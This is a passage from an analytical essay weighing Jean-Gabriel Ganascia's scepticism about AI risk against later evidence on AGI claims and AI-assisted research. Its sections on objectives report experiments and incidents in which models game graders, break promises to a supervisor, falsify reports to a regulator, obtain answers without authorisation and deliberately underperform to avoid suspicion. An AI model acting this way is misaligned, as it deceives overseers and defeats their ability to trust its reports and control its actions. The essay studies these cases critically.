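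Ganascia doesn't misquote Bostrom, so his article isn't a straw man in that sense. But he draws a conclusion that would require an answer to Bostrom, and answers only the weaker idea that a machine must want to harm us. By 2018 Bostrom's book was four years old, and Musk, whom Ganascia does name, had publicly recommended it. Brundage had complained in 2015 that newspaper articles claiming to debunk Musk and Gates often pointed to the limits of existing AI and missed Bostrom's point that highly intelligent systems may be decades away, but keeping them safe is a big enough problem to justify serious research now. Brundage wrote this before Ganascia's book appeared and wasn't talking about him, but the complaint applies to Ganascia's remark that the idea of a rival intelligence belongs to science fiction "at least for now". Leaving Bostrom out is understandable in a three-page article that also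 covers the history of AI and its uses, but the flat denial of any threat is harder to defend.

The charge that Ganascia attacks a weak version of Bostrom is much less certain against the 2017 book. Leroux and Larivée took their list of futurists, which includes Bostrom, from the book, so he does appear in it. The publisher's summary goes further and presents Bostrom, together with Kurzweil, as proclaiming that the Singularity is imminent. That is unfair to Bostrom, who, in a passage Brundage quotes, gives human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and allows that it might come much later. But the summary isn't Ganascia's own argument, and the list doesn't show how he treats orthogonality or instrumental convergence, so this evidence makes the charge plausible but doesn't prove it.

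Neither the summary nor Leroux and Larivée's account mentions Russell. The omission is not a fair criticism of the book, because *Human Compatible* came out two years later and the off-switch paper came out only that same year. It could be a fair criticism only of work Ganascia has written since 2019 that repeats the argument about will without addressing Russell's reply.

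## How the argument stands after AI advances since 2017

Ganascia has remained a public voice on AI, but it is unclear whether he has revised any of his claims since ChatGPT came out. *Jean-Gabriel GANASCIA (Comité d'éthique du CNRS)* (2023), a notice from France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), records that he answered questions on AI from the council's commission on education, culture and communication, but not what he said. The council published the notice in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. The hearing may have taken place earlier, because the notice introduces him as chair of the CNRS ethics committee, a post he left in 2021 by his own account. The evidence of 2025 and 2026 therefore bears on what he wrote in 2017 and 2018, not necessarily on what he thinks now. The people who produced that evidence don't seem to have been responding to him.

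### AGI as science fiction

In 2018 Ganascia described AGI as science fiction, "at least for now". By 2026 OpenAI was saying it had built AGI. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that its president, Greg Brockman, said AGI was here. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the smaller claim that the model was the automated research intern he had wanted.

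OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what to do there. The model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels.

OpenAI adds that the model had earlier helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This contradicts Ganascia less than it may seem, since he already granted in 2018 that machines surpass people in most fields, and gave theorem proving as an example.

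These solutions are much harder to reconcile with the claim Leroux and Larivée take from Ganascia's book, that machines generate no knowledge, because nobody had the answers to those problems before. A defender could reply that the model only helped, so people may have supplied the new ideas.

AGI requires much more than mathematics, and the evidence on open-ended work is more favorable to Ganascia. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that his team studied AI agents doing open-ended research and found limitations in creativity, judgment and other areas. He acknowledges that AI may overcome them in the near future. If GPT-6 Astra shares those limitations, it can't yet do the full range of cognitive tasks people can do, and Brockman's announcement was premature.

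In *Will AI solve biology?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette offers a reason for the gap. He is answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects AI to solve most problems in biology within a few years. Brette objects to inferring that AI will soon surpass people at everything because it has been getting smarter, or that it will eventually solve every problem because it has solved some that everyone thought it couldn't. He points out that AI's great successes have come in games, coding and mathematics, where rules define the whole world. The laws of biology are only models that people have made of a world they don't fully understand, and a scientist has to study the living thing as well as the model. He cites the Human Brain Project, which Ganascia's book also criticises, as a warning. The project's researchers took measurements and built models, but Brette says nobody could use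 the models to understand brain disease or cognition.

Brette's argument allows for AI successes such as solutions to open mathematical problems. But he goes too far in another post when he says that a statistical model of the internet's contradictory text will never reason consistently. If a model writes a proof and a computer checks every line, the proof is consistent even if the training text was contradictory. He could fairly answer that the consistency is guaranteed only by the checker, and that most scientific work has no such checker.

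The idea of AGI now has the "tangible scientific reality" that Ganascia thought it lacked, because people measure progress towards it task by task and argue over whether a particular product has achieved it. But the AGI he mainly had in mind was an artificial being that competes with humanity, and a test score can't show whether a machine has purposes of its own.

### Runaway self-improvement

AI has begun to help build its successors, though the companies doing this disagree about how much difference it makes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that results varied widely by task, with the agents succeeding 79% of the time at checking training runs but failing 75%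 of the time at complex coding for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development".

A simple calculation helps show how far this is from a machine that improves itself. Suppose a research project consists of five such tasks in a row, nobody checks or repeats anything, and one failure ruins the project. At 23% per task, the agents would complete 0.23⁵, or about 0.06%, of such projects. At 46%, they would complete about 2%. Almost every project would still fail without human help, but doubling the success rate on single tasks, which took seven months, would multiply the success rate on whole projects by 32.

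Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was taking over some components of the work, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported that month. This looks like the bottleneck problem Thorstad described.

In late November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and enhance its successors. He could be right in that sense without contradicting the report much, because such help can contribute to progress without measurably speeding up the whole process, and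 the Singularity requires far more than that.

Narayanan argues that people often confuse delegating a task to AI with automating it, and automating a task with automating the whole process it belongs to. He adds that even automating the whole process might not speed up progress, let alone lead to recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. He was commenting on a chart from Anthropic in which the highest level of automation still stood at 0%. He cites software engineering as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks, because it is essential and hard to specify.

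Forecasters often extrapolate from the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares such forecasts with AI companies' internal data. One extrapolation from benchmarks implied that the best models of early September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which are therefore about 12 and 9 minutes. Evidently, agents can complete nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks and still be reliable only on very short ones.

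Naam acknowledges the objections that researchers may give their agents impossible tasks, which would make any model look unreliable, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. He also notes that METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models are accelerating AI progress. He complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

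Ganascia's scepticism holds up better on runaway self-improvement than on AGI. No company has shown AI improvement escaping the control of the people in charge of it, and the best-documented figures count against the fastest forecasts. But AI companies now routinely use AI to help design the next AI, so only runaway improvement is still speculative.

His suspicion of the companies also has a new example. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research at the same time as Pachocki published a warning about the dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. This closely fits Ganascia's image of the arsonist firefighter. But Google's report doesn't fit the pattern, because a company that exaggerated its machines' powers for publicity would not announce that those machines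 had failed to speed up its research.

### Machines and the objectives people assign

Ganascia's main reason for believing machines are safe is his claim that they stay subject to the objectives people give them. It is not obvious what those objectives are for current language models. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which one it learned.

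In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish models that care about users from models that seek reward. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. They then measured how often each copy used a given style and subtracted one rate from the other. In both cases, a model that cares about users should follow the users' supposed preference, and a reward-seeking model should follow the grader's.

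The researchers needed documents about two parties because models that learned only one party's wishes tended to assume that everyone else agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, adopted a coding style after reading that an invented European law required it, reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law. The researchers tested the improved method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users often sided with the grader.

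They then examined four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

In their most striking experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the course of training. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the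 late version wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and used the tool anyway.

The late version already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it read any of the invented documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break them. It became honest when it learned that the grader would reward honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

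Nobody at OpenAI asked for a model that breaks its promises to please a grader. Ganascia could reply that the company did build a process that rewards high scores, and that the model behaved as that process had shaped it to. That is a reasonable defence of the word "subjugated", but it makes the word much less reassuring. People can assign an objective, in the sense of running the training, and still not know what the model has learned to pursue. This problem goes beyond the misspecified objectives that worry Russell, because developers could describe exactly what they want and still get a model that has learned something else.

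Højmark and colleagues also recount a more awkward case for Ganascia, from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another case they cite, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up.

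Training can also lead a model to spoil its own work to avoid suspicion, although this sounds very much like the behaviour of a machine with a will of its own. If training rewards high scores but penalises any cheating that the grader notices, a model may learn both to cheat and to avoid looking suspicious, though nobody chose that combination. This explanation is possible but not established. Even so, neither case shows that a model set its own ends, which is what Ganascia means by moral autonomy.

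The o3 experiments don't show this either. If training on invented memos can move a model from breaking most of its promises to keeping most of them, its conduct looks much more like a response to training than a free choice of purpose. Højmark and colleagues also leave open why a model would seek the grader's approval. Approval might be its final goal, or the model might seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Only the second would be instrumental convergence, and their measurements can't distinguish the two.

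Ganascia can still claim that machines have no will if he counts every learned behaviour as a chain of material causes. But it is then hard to imagine any behaviour that would make him say a machine had a will. His claim therefore fails the test that Leroux and Larivée, following Popper, apply to the Singularity, because no observation could refute it. It also gives no reason to think a machine will be safe, since it is compatible with anything the machine might do.

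### Sceptics who leave the risk open

Some people doubt predictions of superintelligence as much as Ganascia does without relying on his argument about will. Narayanan, for example, doesn't think Anthropic's chart shows that superintelligence or an intelligence explosion is close, and he expects no sudden break even if AI automates every task in most cognitive jobs. He also points to a paradox in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has, by most measures, slowed. He argues that AI makes this worse because people who use the same or similar models end up with similar ideas. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hold back the companies rushing into AI-led research.

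Narayanan differs most clearly from Ganascia on control. Ganascia says that humans "will always maintain power over the decisions to be taken". Narayanan also expects people to keep an important role, but he regards it as a safeguard that they could lose. He writes that people don't need to supervise every task if they can check the overall process at enough points. Fully automated self-improvement could remove those points, and he considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence. A person can hold this view without believing that an intelligence explosion is near or that machines have desires.

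The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, sounds more like Ganascia. He says that the step from anxiety about productive AI agents to fear of extinction "feels very religious". He blames the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies for amplifying every concern, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecasters expected them. But he accepts that companies now have thousands of agents working fairly productively. He objects to how severe people say the risks are and how soon they expect them, and he thinks exaggeration is itself harmful.

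Brette is the closest of these sceptics to Ganascia. In a post on existential risk, he calls fears of evil AI "fantasies" and an anthropomorphic distraction, but says he isn't trying to show that such disasters are impossible. He argues that people have already made autonomous entities that cause the same dangers. He seems to mean companies, since elsewhere he accuses big companies of putting private interests above the general interest and refers to "profit robots". The comparison helps Ganascia by directing attention to the people and institutions behind the technology. It is also a problem for his argument about will, because a company can do great damage in pursuit of profit without anyone in it wanting the damage. Ganascia could answer that a company consists of people, who can have second thoughts.
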